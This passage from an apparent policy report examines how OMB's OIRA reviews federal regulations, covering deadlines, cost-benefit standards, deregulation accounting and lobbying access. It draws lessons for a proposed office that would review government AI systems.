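If silence meant refusal, the agency would have a strong reason to send complete evidence early, and nobody would lose a benefit because of software the office had not examined. But the office could block a system by doing nothing, without giving reasons that anyone could contest. Refusal by silence is also harmful when the new system would replace one that wrongly denies claims, because the old system stays in use.

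The explain-or-return principle in ACUS's statement is a compromise. Copeland's report similarly recommended public letters once a review had lasted more than 120 days. A duty to publish reasons takes little effort to meet and makes it more embarrassing to delay a decision for political reasons. But it does not end the delay on its own, because an office could announce every few months that it needed more analysis while the agency waited.

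The best default probably depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Silence could count as approval for minor systems and routine updates. An agency could not start using a high-impact system without a decision, but if the office had not decided by the deadline, it would have to publish its reasons that day and list the evidence it still needed. A named senior official would then have to decide the case within, for example, 30 days. Any extension should have an end date, and the public record should show whether the agency or the office first suggested it.

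If the review office does not respond in time, a private company would have to be allowed to release its frontier model, unless Congress gives the government a clear power to hold it back.

### Stopped clocks, fast lanes and provisional use

Some reviews will need more time through no fault of the reviewer. An early version of ACUS's statement would have let OIRA stop the clock while an agency responded to its comments. The Center for Progressive Reform argued that this would encourage OIRA to flood agencies with demanding comments, and ACUS removed the provision. The case for stopping the clock is stronger in AI review, where the office may have to wait for an agency to run a new test or for a vendor to provide access. If the clock kept running, an agency could use up the review period by answering slowly. The office could be allowed one stop per review, for a single written list of missing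 items, so that it would have to work out early what it needed. It could also publish both the total number of days and the number that counted toward the deadline.

Fast lanes are useful if the office chooses the right cases for them. Clark's memorandum selects rules by whether they remove or add regulation, so a complicated repeal can get a shorter deadline than a simple new protection. An AI office under pressure to promote adoption might similarly rush any system that promised to save money. Selecting systems by how much the office already knows about them would be more sensible. If another agency has used the same version for the same task and measured its errors, the reviewers have less to do. Even then, a fast lane can slow down other cases if the same staff handle both, because meeting a 14-day limit leaves them less time for ordinary reviews.

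Provisional use would let an agency start on a small scale while the review continued. It is roughly equivalent to an interim final rule in rulemaking, which takes effect before the agency deals with public comments. Provisional use would also produce evidence for the review. The fraud software could first rank claims without showing investigators the results, and the agency could compare the rankings with what the investigators found on their own. If the rankings were accurate enough, the agency could try the software in one region, with a person examining every claim it flagged.

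Provisional permission would not be acceptable for a system that can do lasting harm with one mistake, such as a tool that identifies people for arrest. Even with the fraud software, staff might come to depend on it, which would make it harder for the office to refuse approval later. Provisional permission should expire on a fixed date unless the office approves the system, so that an agency that was slow to finish the tests would lose the software.

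## What standard the reviewer applies

OIRA judges draft rules mainly by cost-benefit analysis, which estimates a decision's good and bad effects, in money where possible, so that officials can compare the decision with its alternatives. OMB explains how to prepare the analysis in Circular A-4. Because all agencies work from the same circular, a rule on truck brakes and a rule on drinking water should in theory face the same test.

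### How Circular A-4 works

The agency first shows that a problem exists and what causes it. It then lists possible solutions, including doing nothing, and estimates what each would change compared with a baseline, the world without the new rule. It puts a money value on as many effects as it can and describes the rest in words. Subtracting the costs from the benefits gives the net benefit.

An early mistake in a regulatory analysis can invalidate the conclusions that depend on it. Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes a 2015 rule on inspecting catfish plants. The Agriculture Department knew of only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. But its analysts assumed that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken, so they predicted that the rule would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked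 to catfish.

Even with sound evidence, the result can depend on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits. Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and prevents $300 million of harm 25 years from now. To find what that benefit is worth today, the analyst divides $300 million by (1 + the discount rate) to the power of 25:

| Discount rate | Benefit in today's value | Net benefit |
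|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | $55 million | −$45 million |
| 3 percent | $143 million | +$43 million |
| 2 percent | $183 million | +$83 million |

The rule fails at a 7 percent discount rate and passes at 3 percent, although the evidence about the harm is the same. The rate matters most for harms that take years to appear, such as cancer. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* objects to the premise that a life saved today is worth more than a life saved later. But without discounting, a tiny benefit that lasted forever would justify almost any cost now.

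### A yardstick that moved

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 told agencies to present their results at discount rates of both 7 and 3 percent. The rule in the example would have passed at one rate and failed at the other, leaving officials to decide which result to emphasize.

In November 2023, the Biden administration dropped the 7 percent rate and set a default of 2 percent, with lower rates for effects in the distant future. The draft had proposed 1.7 percent (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The final version also kept a recommendation on distributional weighting, which lets an agency value a dollar gained by a poor household more than a dollar gained by a rich one. Early in 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which instructed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 text (White House, 2025). The example rule would therefore have gone from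 a mixed verdict to a clear pass and back in less than two years.

OMB had based its 1.7 percent discount rate on the average return on long-term government debt over 30 years, after inflation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* called that method arbitrary and described the rate as "an ethical choice, not an objective one." The institute is right that data can't fully determine how much weight to give people in the future, but that doesn't mean any number would do equally well. A fixed rate is also still useful, because requiring every agency to use the same published rate keeps each one from picking a rate that makes its own rule look good.

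### Did review make the analyses better?

In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley used a list of yes-or-no questions to test 74 analyses that EPA wrote between 1982 and 1999, under three presidents. One question was whether the analysis put a money value on at least some benefits. All 74 put a money value on some costs, but only about half did so for any benefits, and 69 percent gave no figure for net benefits. Net benefits were not always hard to calculate, since 16 of the 39 analyses that priced some costs and some benefits never compared the two.

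Hahn and Dudley found no clear trend over time. The share of analyses that calculated net benefits rose from 26 percent under Reagan to 39 percent under Clinton, while the share that estimated the costs of alternatives in dollars fell from 78 to 43 percent.

Jerry Ellig's study covers later years and more agencies. Pairs of trained evaluators at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, read the analyses for 130 economically significant rules proposed from 2008 to 2013, all of which required or prohibited something. They gave each analysis up to five points each for explaining the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. The average was 10.7 points out of 20, and the best analysis scored 18. Explanations of the problem scored lowest, averaging 2.2 out of five. For 59 percent of the rules, the agency didn't explain how any part of the analysis had affected its decisions.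 Ellig (2015) told a Senate committee that agencies often seemed to write the analyses to justify decisions they had already made.

The quality of regulatory analysis changed little under a new president. Mercatus Center (2011), using a longer list of criteria, reports an average score of about 27 out of 60 for both 2008 and 2009. According to The Regulatory Review's *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, no year from 2008 to 2011 differed significantly from the average for the whole period.

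These studies do not show that review was useless. OIRA was already reviewing rules in 1982, so Hahn and Dudley had no earlier period for comparison. Review might have improved the analyses at the start and then kept them at the same mediocre level. Ellig and Fike (2013), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, found that rules that spent longer at OIRA tended to have better analyses, which is some evidence that review helps. OIRA's questions may have caused the improvement, or important rules may get both a longer review and more work from the agency beforehand. Better analysis also does not guarantee better rules. Ellig and Fike cite one earlier study in which cost-effectiveness did not improve when OIRA review began, and another in which the cost per life saved had almost no effect on whether a proposed rule was rejected.

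After decades of review, the analyses still varied, mostly within agencies rather than between them. Among agencies with more than three rules in Ellig's sample, every agency's average score was within two points of the overall average. But scores ranged from 2 to 14 within the Department of Health and Human Services and from 7 to 17 within the Agriculture Department. A reviewer who relied on an agency's reputation would therefore often misjudge individual analyses.

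### What the scores leave out

Critics of cost-benefit analysis, such as Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman, argue that it is biased against regulation, partly because companies can usually put a price on what a rule will cost them, while many of the benefits have no market price. A scorecard can repeat this bias if it gives points for pricing benefits. Hahn and Dudley accept that some rules will score badly however hard the agency works. One of their examples required more industries to tell the public about the toxic chemicals they release, and the value of that information is very hard to estimate. High scores can also mislead. EPA's analysis of its ozone standard scored very well, although it left out ozone's benefit in blocking ultraviolet light.

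Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey also tried to show that cost-benefit analysis would have rejected past environmental decisions that almost everyone now supports. In *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Alan Carlin (2005), an EPA economist writing in a personal capacity, questions that evidence. By his account, they chose cases that they thought everyone would consider good decisions. Such cases can show that the method sometimes fails, but not how often. Estimating how often would also require looking at decisions that turned out badly and that a cost-benefit test might have stopped.

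Unpriced benefits are a problem, but Ellig's results also complicate the charge of bias. Agencies scored higher on benefits (3.2) than on costs (2.6) because many analyses left out whole categories of costs, such as higher prices.

### Unequal treatment

A common standard can still lead to unequal treatment if the reviewer applies it to some agencies more often than to others. EPA drew particular attention under both Nixon and George W. Bush. That may be fair, because EPA's rules account for more than half of the total cost of federal regulation, by the estimates that Hahn and Dudley cite. It would be unfair if OIRA demanded stronger evidence from EPA than from another agency for a rule with similar effects. The scores cannot show whether OIRA did so, because they measure what agencies wrote and not what OIRA asked of them.

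Reviews are inconsistent between administrations mainly because parts of the standard change, such as the discount rate. An agency can at least anticipate those changes and redo its calculations. Applying different standards to different kinds of action under the same president is harder to defend, and the clearest example is the treatment of repeals.

Executive Order 14192 requires ten repeals for each new rule. It also requires agencies to keep the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, "significantly less than zero" in fiscal year 2025. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) sets the counting rules. A new rule counts only if it is significant and imposes costs. A deregulatory action counts if it reduces costs, even if it is not significant, and it can be a guidance document or a change to a form.

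OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1, with savings of $211.8 billion. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that these numbers overstate the deregulation. Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government publishes rules in force. The Treasury Department claimed 61 percent of the savings without repealing any rules. It mostly declared old tax guidance obsolete, including guidance on provisions that Congress had already repealed. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion, but two of its actions ended a chemical security program whose legal authority had expired in 2023, so it is hard to see what companies were still spending to comply with it.

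Fourteen agencies reported a combined 108 deregulatory actions and savings of zero, to the nearest million dollars. Those actions still raised the ratio. OIRA defends the uneven definitions on the grounds that significant rules impose most of the measurable costs and that counting small repeals encourages agencies to look for them. That is a reasonable way to motivate agencies, but it makes the ratio a poor measure of how much regulation they removed.

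The savings also depend on how long each action is assumed to last. According to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, agencies normally assume that every action lasts forever and discount its effects at 7 percent, so a saving of $1 million a year counts as about $14.3 million. If a later president restored the rule after eight years, the saving would be worth only about $6 million. The $211.8 billion is likewise a total for all future years, equivalent to about $14.8 billion a year.

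The accounting omits benefits. Suppose a repeal saves companies $50 million a year but adds $80 million a year in medical bills. If the agency has always classed avoided medical bills as a benefit of regulation, the repeal counts as a $50 million saving, although it leaves the country $30 million worse off. Clark notes that agencies must still weigh both sides under Executive Order 12866, so an honest analyst would find the loss. But an official trying to meet the target has a reason to prefer that repeal to one that saves $40 million and harms nobody.

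Supporters of the order see the results as proof that discipline works. *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* (Owens, 2026) credits OIRA's new authority over independent agencies with part of the success, including $4.2 billion in savings at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Owens reasons that all the counted regulatory actions were subject to OIRA review. But the definition he quotes covers only the five new rules. The commission's 23 deregulatory actions did not have to be significant to be counted, so the accounting does not show that OIRA reviewed them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center accepts that the administration has greatly slowed the issuing of new rules. But outsiders cannot check the savings because OIRA has not published a cost worksheet for each action.

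The procedures for repeals are lighter too. OIRA's October 2025 memorandum gives repeals faster review and lets agencies presume that they do not require the separate consultations with states and tribes, or the separate analyses of energy supply and small businesses, that several executive orders call for. It also encourages agencies to count greater private freedom as a benefit of repeal, and to describe that benefit in words if they cannot measure it. Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* observes that this makes deregulation a separate category. The memorandum still tells agencies to quantify effects when they can, and an agency repealing a recent rule can reuse much of the original analysis. But that analysis will also include the benefits people would lose, and states that prepared for the rule may be affected as much by its repeal as by its adoption.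 Ellig and Fike found signs that agencies were already analyzing revisions of old rules less thoroughly from 2008 to 2010.

### AI has no common unit

Economists have long studied how to price many effects of regulation, including small reductions in the risk of death. A reviewer of AI has no accepted price for a wrongly delayed benefit claim, a higher error rate for one ethnic group, or a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Even with prices, it would be difficult to add these effects together, because savings for taxpayers would not justify unlawful discrimination.

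Take the fraud-ranking software described earlier. Suppose investigators can open 40,000 of the agency's two million claims each year, and staff now choose which ones. The agency tests the software on past claims and gets these results:

| | Staff choose | Software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims found | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Honest claims delayed | 32,000 | 28,000 |
| Delayed claims among the 200,000 from people with limited English | 3,200 | 6,000 |
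| Delayed claims among the other 1.8 million | 28,800 | 22,000 |

If each fraudulent claim costs $2,000, the software saves an extra $8 million a year for $300,000 and delays fewer honest people overall, so it would easily pass a cost-benefit test. But it almost doubles the number of honest people with limited English who have to wait. Whether it should be approved depends on the standard the reviewer applies.

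### Standards an AI office could use

With a fixed checklist, the reviewer would ask whether the agency had tested the software, assessed its impact, trained its staff and so on, much like OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI. The agency did test the software, so it would probably pass. A checklist makes agencies produce the same kinds of evidence, and two reviewers will usually agree on whether a document exists, but it doesn't establish whether the results are good enough. Ellig notes that studies using checklists to evaluate regulatory analyses found a stated problem in 70 to 80 percent of them or more, while his evaluators found a reasonably thorough explanation in only 42 percent. The studies covered different rules, but it is clearly easier for an agency to satisfy a checklist item than to answer a question well.

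A written risk threshold sets a limit in advance. The office might decide that fraud software may not delay honest claims from any group at more than twice the rate for everyone else. Here the rates are 3 percent and about 1.2 percent, so the software fails. Every agency using such software would face the same limit, and vendors would know what they had to meet. Most of the discretion would move to the people who set the limit and choose which groups to measure. They would need different limits for different uses, since a two-week delay is much less serious than a wrongful arrest. A new administration could also change the limits, as it can change the discount rate. The office should therefore publish its reasons for each limit and avoid changing one while a system is under review.

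Comparing the software with the human process is the standard closest to Circular A-4, which also measures a proposal against a baseline. This comparison stops a reviewer from rejecting software for mistakes that staff make more often. But the answer here depends on whose results the reviewer compares, because the software is better for claimants as a whole and worse for those with limited English. An agency may also have poor records of its staff's mistakes and would then have to measure them first. If the staff perform very badly, almost any software will look like an improvement, so the office would still need a minimum standard.

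**Reasoned judgment.** The office could instead weigh all the evidence and publish its decision. Later reviewers would have to follow that decision or explain why they did not. The office might, for example, let the agency use the software for English-speaking claimants while the vendor improved it for others, a result that no formula would produce. Published precedents would make decisions in similar cases more consistent over time, but the first few decisions would depend heavily on who made them, and precedents would build up slowly for kinds of cases the office rarely saw.

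An AI office would probably need all of these standards for different parts of the job. It could use a checklist to determine whether a submission was complete. It could then compare the system with the existing process, both overall and for each affected group, and apply fixed limits to the few harms that no saving should outweigh. It would need judgment and precedents for the remaining trade-offs. To find out how consistent its judgment was, it could have two reviewers assess a sample of submissions separately, as the Mercatus Center did with its evaluators, and publish how often they disagreed.

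The same standard should apply when an agency wants to remove a safeguard. If an agency must show that human checks on flagged claims are unnecessary before it adopts the software without them, it should have to show the same before it drops them a year later. The office should also not judge agencies by a total that counts only one side of the results. An agency that reported the staff hours its AI saved, but not the honest claims it delayed, would repeat the main flaw in the ten-for-one accounting.

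Frontier models need a different comparison because they have no single task and replace no single human process. A reviewer could ask how much more a new model would help an attacker than publicly available models already do. Companies could at least test their models against that baseline themselves, although the result would change each time a competitor released a stronger model.

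## What the reviewer can change or stop

A reviewer's standard has little effect if agencies can ignore it. According to Ballotpedia, OIRA completed 554 reviews in 2024 and labeled 486 of the drafts (88 percent) "consistent with change." The same tables show no returned rules from January 2017 to January 2026, when OIRA completed about 4,360 reviews. Based on these figures, OIRA appears to change most drafts and reject none.

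Neither figure measures influence well, and researchers have not found a much better measure. Political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, who examined nearly 1,500 final rules, wrote that scholars know "remarkably little" about how strongly review affects what agencies issue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review* (2019).

### How reviews end

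Ballotpedia takes its counts from RegInfo. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* gives the same totals for 2023 and 2024 and differs by two reviews for 2022, so the totals seem reliable. The outcomes are harder to confirm because OIRA's *EO Review Counts*, a running total of more than 47,000 reviews, sorts them by agency and type of rule but not by result. Ballotpedia's tables also contain small errors. For example, the monthly figures for 2025 add up to 449 reviews, one fewer than the annual total.

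Agencies withdrew 86 drafts in 2025, but 71 of those withdrawals came in January, when the presidency changed hands. They also withdrew 30 drafts in January 2017 and 67 in January 2021, when new presidents took office. New presidents usually pull back their predecessors' unfinished rules, so the January withdrawals mostly reflect elections and not OIRA's opinion of the drafts. In the rest of 2025, agencies withdrew about 4 percent of the drafts under review, compared with 3 to 6.5 percent in years without a change of president.

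Even an ordinary withdrawal is hard to interpret, because neither OIRA nor the agency has to explain it. On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent OIRA a final rule to carry out part of the administration's AI Action Plan, then withdrew the rule in March. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, could not explain the withdrawal and expected a revised version to follow.

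Returns were briefly more common under John Graham, who became OIRA administrator in July 2001. In his first eight months, OIRA returned 21 of the nearly 400 rules it reviewed, more than in the previous seven years combined. Over the next 15 months, it returned only two of more than 850. Agencies had probably learned what would lead to a return and changed their drafts accordingly, though OIRA may instead have become less strict. The change in agencies' drafts may also explain why there have been no returns since 2017.

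### GAO's study of 85 rules

Those figures on returns come from *Rulemaking* (2003), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report is also one of the few studies to examine what changed in rules labeled "consistent with change," a label that covers changes of any size.

GAO looked at the 642 reviews that OIRA completed between July 2001 and June 2002. About half ended with a changed draft, a much smaller share than in 2024. GAO selected 85 rules that nine health, safety and environmental agencies or offices had changed or withdrawn, or that OIRA had returned to them. Its staff read the files and interviewed officials to find out what OIRA had asked for.

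OIRA significantly affected 25 of the 85 rules, meaning that it altered their scope, impact or estimated costs and benefits, returned them for substantive reasons, or had them withdrawn. Of the 71 rules labeled "consistent with change," only 17 met that test. For example, EPA removed manganese from a list of hazardous substances at OIRA's suggestion. In another 34, OIRA mainly affected the agency's explanation or its questions to the public. The remaining 20 had only minor changes from OIRA or none. In one truck safety rule, OIRA asked the agency to delete a redundant sentence and correct the number of an executive order.

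OIRA's influence was also uneven. It significantly affected 20 of the 36 rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EPA's air and water offices, but only five of the other 49. OIRA's staff suggested that this was because some agencies send more important rules. GAO's figures give that explanation limited support. OIRA significantly affected 36 percent of the economically significant rules and 28 percent of the others, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. None of the six FAA rules it affected was economically significant.

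The study probably misses some of OIRA's influence. GAO left out rules that OIRA cleared without change, although OIRA told GAO that it can have the most effect during informal review. If an agency makes every change OIRA wants before submitting a draft, the database will list the rule as cleared without change.

In another respect, GAO may have given OIRA too much credit, because the office often relays requests from other parts of the government. OIRA returned one FAA rule, on aircraft repair stations, because the State Department worried about its effect on treaties. FAA officials told GAO that the two agencies had already settled the matter, so the return may have been a misunderstanding.

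### Who asks for the changes

Steven Croley, a law professor, studied OIRA's records from 1981 to 2000 and talked to senior officials there (2003 article, summarized in Bressman and Vandenbergh 2006, *Inside the Administrative State*). He concluded that review concentrated on environmental rules but was at least partly technocratic, with career staff doing the cost-benefit work. He found that rules were no more likely to change when political appointees from other White House offices attended OIRA's meetings with outsiders, and that the type of interest group at a meeting made no difference.

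His data showed whether a rule changed, but not whether it became stricter or weaker. If an appointee had a pollution limit greatly weakened, the data would record it the same way as a minor wording change. The lack of a correlation is some evidence against routine political interference, but it cannot rule out interference in a few important cases.

Bressman and Vandenbergh interviewed top political appointees who served at EPA from 1989 to 2001, under one Republican and one Democratic president. These officials said that OIRA influenced many day-to-day issues but often had less influence than other White House offices on major rules. Those offices formed coalitions for or against EPA and enlisted OIRA to help. The officials also described review as unsystematic, since it often depended on which rules interested particular people in the White House.

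According to the interviews, OIRA had enough resources to analyze costs and benefits and somewhat improved coordination between agencies. But it did little to make EPA's own rules consistent, and it regularly pushed them in a deregulatory direction, even when the President's priorities were different. Appointees from the two administrations largely agreed, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain their answers. They still had reason to resent the reviewer, and EPA's experience is a poor guide to what happened at agencies whose rules OIRA seldom touched.

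The two best-known accounts from the Obama years differ in much the same way. Sunstein, who ran OIRA, describes it as a "conveyer and a convener" that usually seeks consensus instead of pressing its own views. He writes that long reviews are usually due to other agencies' unsettled concerns, often on technical points that career specialists are working through. Agencies accept this partly because they can comment on one another's rules.

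Lisa Heinzerling, who headed EPA's policy office for part of Sunstein's time at OIRA, gave a contrary account in *Inside EPA* (2014). She found the division of authority ad hoc and chaotic. OIRA reviewed many rules that were not economically significant, sometimes because they interested its staff. Rules failed for reasons agencies could not always discover. She also thought the deadlines had become meaningless.

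Both accounts could be accurate. Sunstein describes the whole caseload, most of which is uncontroversial, while Heinzerling saw the agency that OIRA challenged most. EPA may attribute to OIRA an objection that Sunstein attributes to another department, if OIRA delivers it without saying who raised it. Heinzerling's account of how cases get chosen is more convincing, because Bressman and Vandenbergh heard much the same from officials of two earlier administrations.

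### The 2011 ozone standard

The dispute over ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, shows who decides when a rule matters a lot to the White House. In 2008, the Bush administration set the limit at 75 parts per billion, although EPA's scientific advisers had recommended between 60 and 70. Under President Obama, EPA reconsidered, and in July 2011 it sent OIRA a final rule with a limit of 70. EPA estimated that the rule would cost $19 billion to $25 billion a year and bring benefits of $13 billion to $37 billion. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA could not consider the costs when choosing the limit.

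On September 2, Obama asked EPA's administrator, Lisa Jackson, to withdraw the rule. Sunstein sent her a return letter the same day, saying the President had told him to do so. The official reasons were that EPA was due to review the standard again in 2013 and that newer science would soon be available. Obama also mentioned the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. EPA adopted a limit of 70 in October 2015, so the weaker standard stayed in place for four more years.

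OIRA's records list the ozone decision as an ordinary return, but the President made it. Watts, in *Controlling Presidential Control*, criticizes the habit of treating presidential influence as bad and decisions by experts as good. That warning is fair, since voters can hold a president responsible but not a desk officer. But Congress had given the ozone judgment to EPA's administrator and told her to base it on health. A president may reasonably ask an agency to wait for better evidence, but when he also mentions the economy, outsiders cannot easily tell whether cost was the real reason.

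### Did the changes make rules better?

An office can change many rules without improving any of them. The clearest evidence of improvement in GAO's report concerns an EPA proposal to protect fish from the cooling systems of existing power plants. OIRA recommended a more flexible version, similar to one that the electric industry had asked for. EPA's yearly estimates for the two versions were:

| | EPA's draft | OIRA's option |
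|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $890 million | $735 million |
| Costs | $610 million | $280 million |
| Net benefits | $280 million | $455 million |

OIRA's option gave up $155 million in benefits to save $330 million in costs, so it was better by OIRA's test. Whether it was better overall depends on how well EPA had valued preventing harm to fish and rivers, the kind of benefit that critics of cost-benefit analysis say agencies undervalue.

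Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA at the time, point out in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026) that the Supreme Court upheld the rule's cost-benefit approach in 2009. The Court ruled that EPA could lawfully weigh costs this way, but it did not have to decide whether the estimates were right.

The other cases are less clear. At OMB's suggestion, the Agriculture Department removed some payments to farmers from a proposal on foot-and-mouth disease. This saved the government money, but a department official told GAO that it could make an outbreak harder to stop. EPA had planned to let steel plants trade pollution allowances between their discharge pipes if they cut the total by an extra 10 to 15 percent. OIRA had EPA remove the extra cut, which lowered both the costs and the benefits. In other cases, only the estimates changed. For a proposal on boat and motorcycle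 engines, EPA reduced its estimate of manufacturers' costs by $4 million a year and raised its estimate of fuel savings by $4.3 million. If the new numbers were more accurate, the public got a better analysis of the same rule.

GAO concluded that 22 of the 25 significantly affected rules had changes to their costs and benefits, or to the estimates of them. It did not determine how many of the 22 improved as a result, and for some rules the files did not contain enough information to tell.

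Graham and Noe also argue that OIRA settles disputes between agencies and can help rules survive in court, now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the earlier critique of OIRA's checking role and later ran the office under President Biden, agrees on both points. Revesz (2024) also rejects the standard story that Reagan introduced central review all at once to hold back regulation, and traces its roots to the New Deal. Agreement between a Bush administrator and a Biden administrator lends the case some support, though all three have worked at OIRA and Graham and Noe acknowledge that they may be biased. A stronger test would compare how often courts strike down rules that OIRA changed heavily with how often they strike down similar rules that it barely changed.

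### Five powers for an AI reviewer

An AI review office could have the power to advise an agency, set conditions, delay a system, veto it, or recall it after approval. The fraud-ranking software described earlier is a useful test because it performs better than staff overall but delays a larger number of honest claimants with limited English.

If the office could only **advise**, it would point out the problem and the agency could go ahead anyway. Advice leaves responsibility with the agency and probably works well on matters the agency does not feel strongly about, such as how it explains a system to the public. It is weakest when an agency has already spent heavily on a project. The agency should at least have to answer the advice in writing before using the system.

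Conditions would let the office approve the software for some claims and not others, or require staff to choose which claims to investigate when the claimant has limited English. This is closest to what OIRA does when it clears a rule with changes. But a change to a rule appears in the published text and has the force of law, while a condition on software works only if someone checks that the agency follows it. Each condition should therefore include a measurable limit and a deadline. For example, the office might require proof within six months that the software meets the limit on unequal delays suggested earlier.

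Delay is the easiest power to misuse because it does not look like a decision. Based on the test results given earlier, holding the software for six months would spare about 1,400 honest claimants with limited English. It would also make about 3,400 other honest people wait who otherwise would not, and investigators would miss about 2,000 fraudulent claims. There may be good reasons to accept that trade, but an official who puts off the decision never has to give them. The office should not have a separate power to delay. It should have time to finish its tests and then be required to approve the software, refuse it or set conditions.

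OIRA's record suggests that a **veto** would have most of its effect without being used. Agencies would fix their systems to avoid a refusal, and they would take the office's conditions more seriously. But an agency might also abandon a useful system because it expected a refusal, and the loss would not appear in any statistics. To reduce that risk, the office should publish its reasons for each refusal, so that agencies do not have to guess what it will accept. Agencies would also need a clear way to appeal. If the office were in the White House, the President would make the final decision, as on ozone, and could either uphold a refusal or side with the agency head and overturn it.

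OIRA has no power of recall, only prompt letters that agencies can ignore. An AI office would need more than that, because a system can start making new mistakes long after approval. Recall is more disruptive than refusal because, by the time the office finds the problem, the agency may have reassigned the staff who used to choose the claims. A recall order should be narrow, and should name the version and use it covers and what the agency must do to have the order lifted. The export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers in June 2026, for example, reached much further than the risk behind them. In the fraud case, the office could stop the software from ranking claims from people with limited English and leave the rest running. It could also require agencies to keep a working fallback for any high-impact system.

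The office should probably approve systems with conditions as its normal practice, and keep veto and recall for agencies that do not meet them. If it could only veto, it would have to either block a useful but flawed system or approve it as is, and it would be under pressure to approve.

### Pressure without a written decision

Officials can often get what they want without using formal power. Suppose someone at the review office calls an agency's Chief AI Officer and says that the fraud software will have trouble if it comes from a particular vendor. The agency switches vendors and gets the new product approved without changes. The office's statistics would show a system that needed no correction. A court could examine only the agency's choice of vendor, and the losing company would not know whom to challenge. The call might have been sound technical advice, a favor to a competitor or a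 misunderstanding like the one over repair stations, and later reviewers could not find out which.

Pressure can also favor approval. A White House official who wants the savings from a system could tell the reviewers to stop asking about its errors. The approval would then look like the result of a clean review.

Banning informal talks would be a mistake, because they often solve problems before an agency has committed itself. GAO accepted that officials should be able to discuss regulatory matters in general without recording every conversation, but it recommended that agencies document any substantive change they make at OIRA's suggestion, whether before or after formal submission. OMB rejected most of GAO's recommendations, and OIRA argued that disclosing early exchanges could have a "chilling effect" on such exchanges. GAO saw no sign of this where agencies already disclosed changes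 made at OIRA's suggestion.

An AI office could follow the same principle by treating a request as binding only if it is in writing. The request would name the person or agency that wanted the change and give the reason. The agency making the change would run the system on the same old cases before and after. If the change cut delays for claimants with limited English but let more fraud through, the office would know the size of both effects and could judge whether its request had improved the system.

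## Who outside government gets heard

Companies and advocacy groups also try to persuade the reviewer, and OIRA's critics have long suspected that the companies usually win. Capture means that the office keeps favoring a narrow interest at the public's expense, and counting meetings is not enough to prove it. A company has access if OIRA hears its case, and it has influence if OIRA then asks for a change it would not otherwise have wanted. Influence can be harmless or even help the public, as when a carmaker points out an arithmetic error in a safety rule. Capture can also happen without any meetings, for example if officials hope to work for the industry later.

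### How to get a meeting

OIRA's *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094 (Modernizing Regulatory Review)* (2023) describes an "open door" policy, under which the office tries to grant every request for a meeting about a rule under review. At the time, a group filled in a form on RegInfo, and OIRA arranged a call, usually audio-only. Officials listened and sometimes asked questions, but did not reveal what they thought of the rule. Most rules attracted fewer than five requests, and very few more than 50.

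Jamie Conrad, a lawyer who has attended dozens of these meetings on behalf of regulated companies, points out that the executive order sets procedures for them but does not authorize them. In *OIRA's Draft Guidance on EO 12866 Meetings*, Conrad describes a typical meeting as a half-hour session with the desk officer, who rarely asks anything.

OIRA waits for people to come forward, which favors groups that follow the office closely. When requests exceeded the time available, the 2023 guidance tried to compensate by giving earlier slots to those who had not taken part in the previous three years. Conrad objected that OIRA must treat everyone who asks equally, although he conceded that the law on this is uncertain. In practice the priority would seldom have mattered, because OIRA could nearly always fit everyone in.

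Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* notes that well-connected groups may also bypass OIRA and take their concerns to political appointees elsewhere in the White House, where outsiders have trouble tracing the contact. A memo that surfaced in November 2026 requires White House Office staff to get approval from White House lawyers before meeting registered lobbyists at the White House about policy, according to IANS's *White House tightens lobbyist meeting rules* (2026). The visible text does not mention meetings held elsewhere or give criteria for approval. OIRA is part of OMB, which is separate from the White House Office, so the memo may not apply to OIRA.

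### Who uses the open door

The Center for Progressive Reform counted OIRA's meetings from October 2001 to June 2011. In that period OIRA conducted 6,194 reviews and held 1,080 meetings, so most reviews involved no meeting. Of the 5,759 appearances by outsiders, industry representatives made 3,763 (about 65 percent) and public interest groups made 708 (about 12 percent), according to Somberg (2011) in *OIRA's All-You-Can-Meet Policy in Practice*. The imbalance was slightly smaller under Obama than under Bush. About 43 percent of the meetings took place before the agency published its proposal, when the public could not yet read the text.

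Rules discussed in a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change. ProPublica reported that EPA produced 11 percent of the rules under review but accounted for 41 percent of the meetings, and that 84 percent of its rules changed, compared with 65 percent of other agencies' rules.

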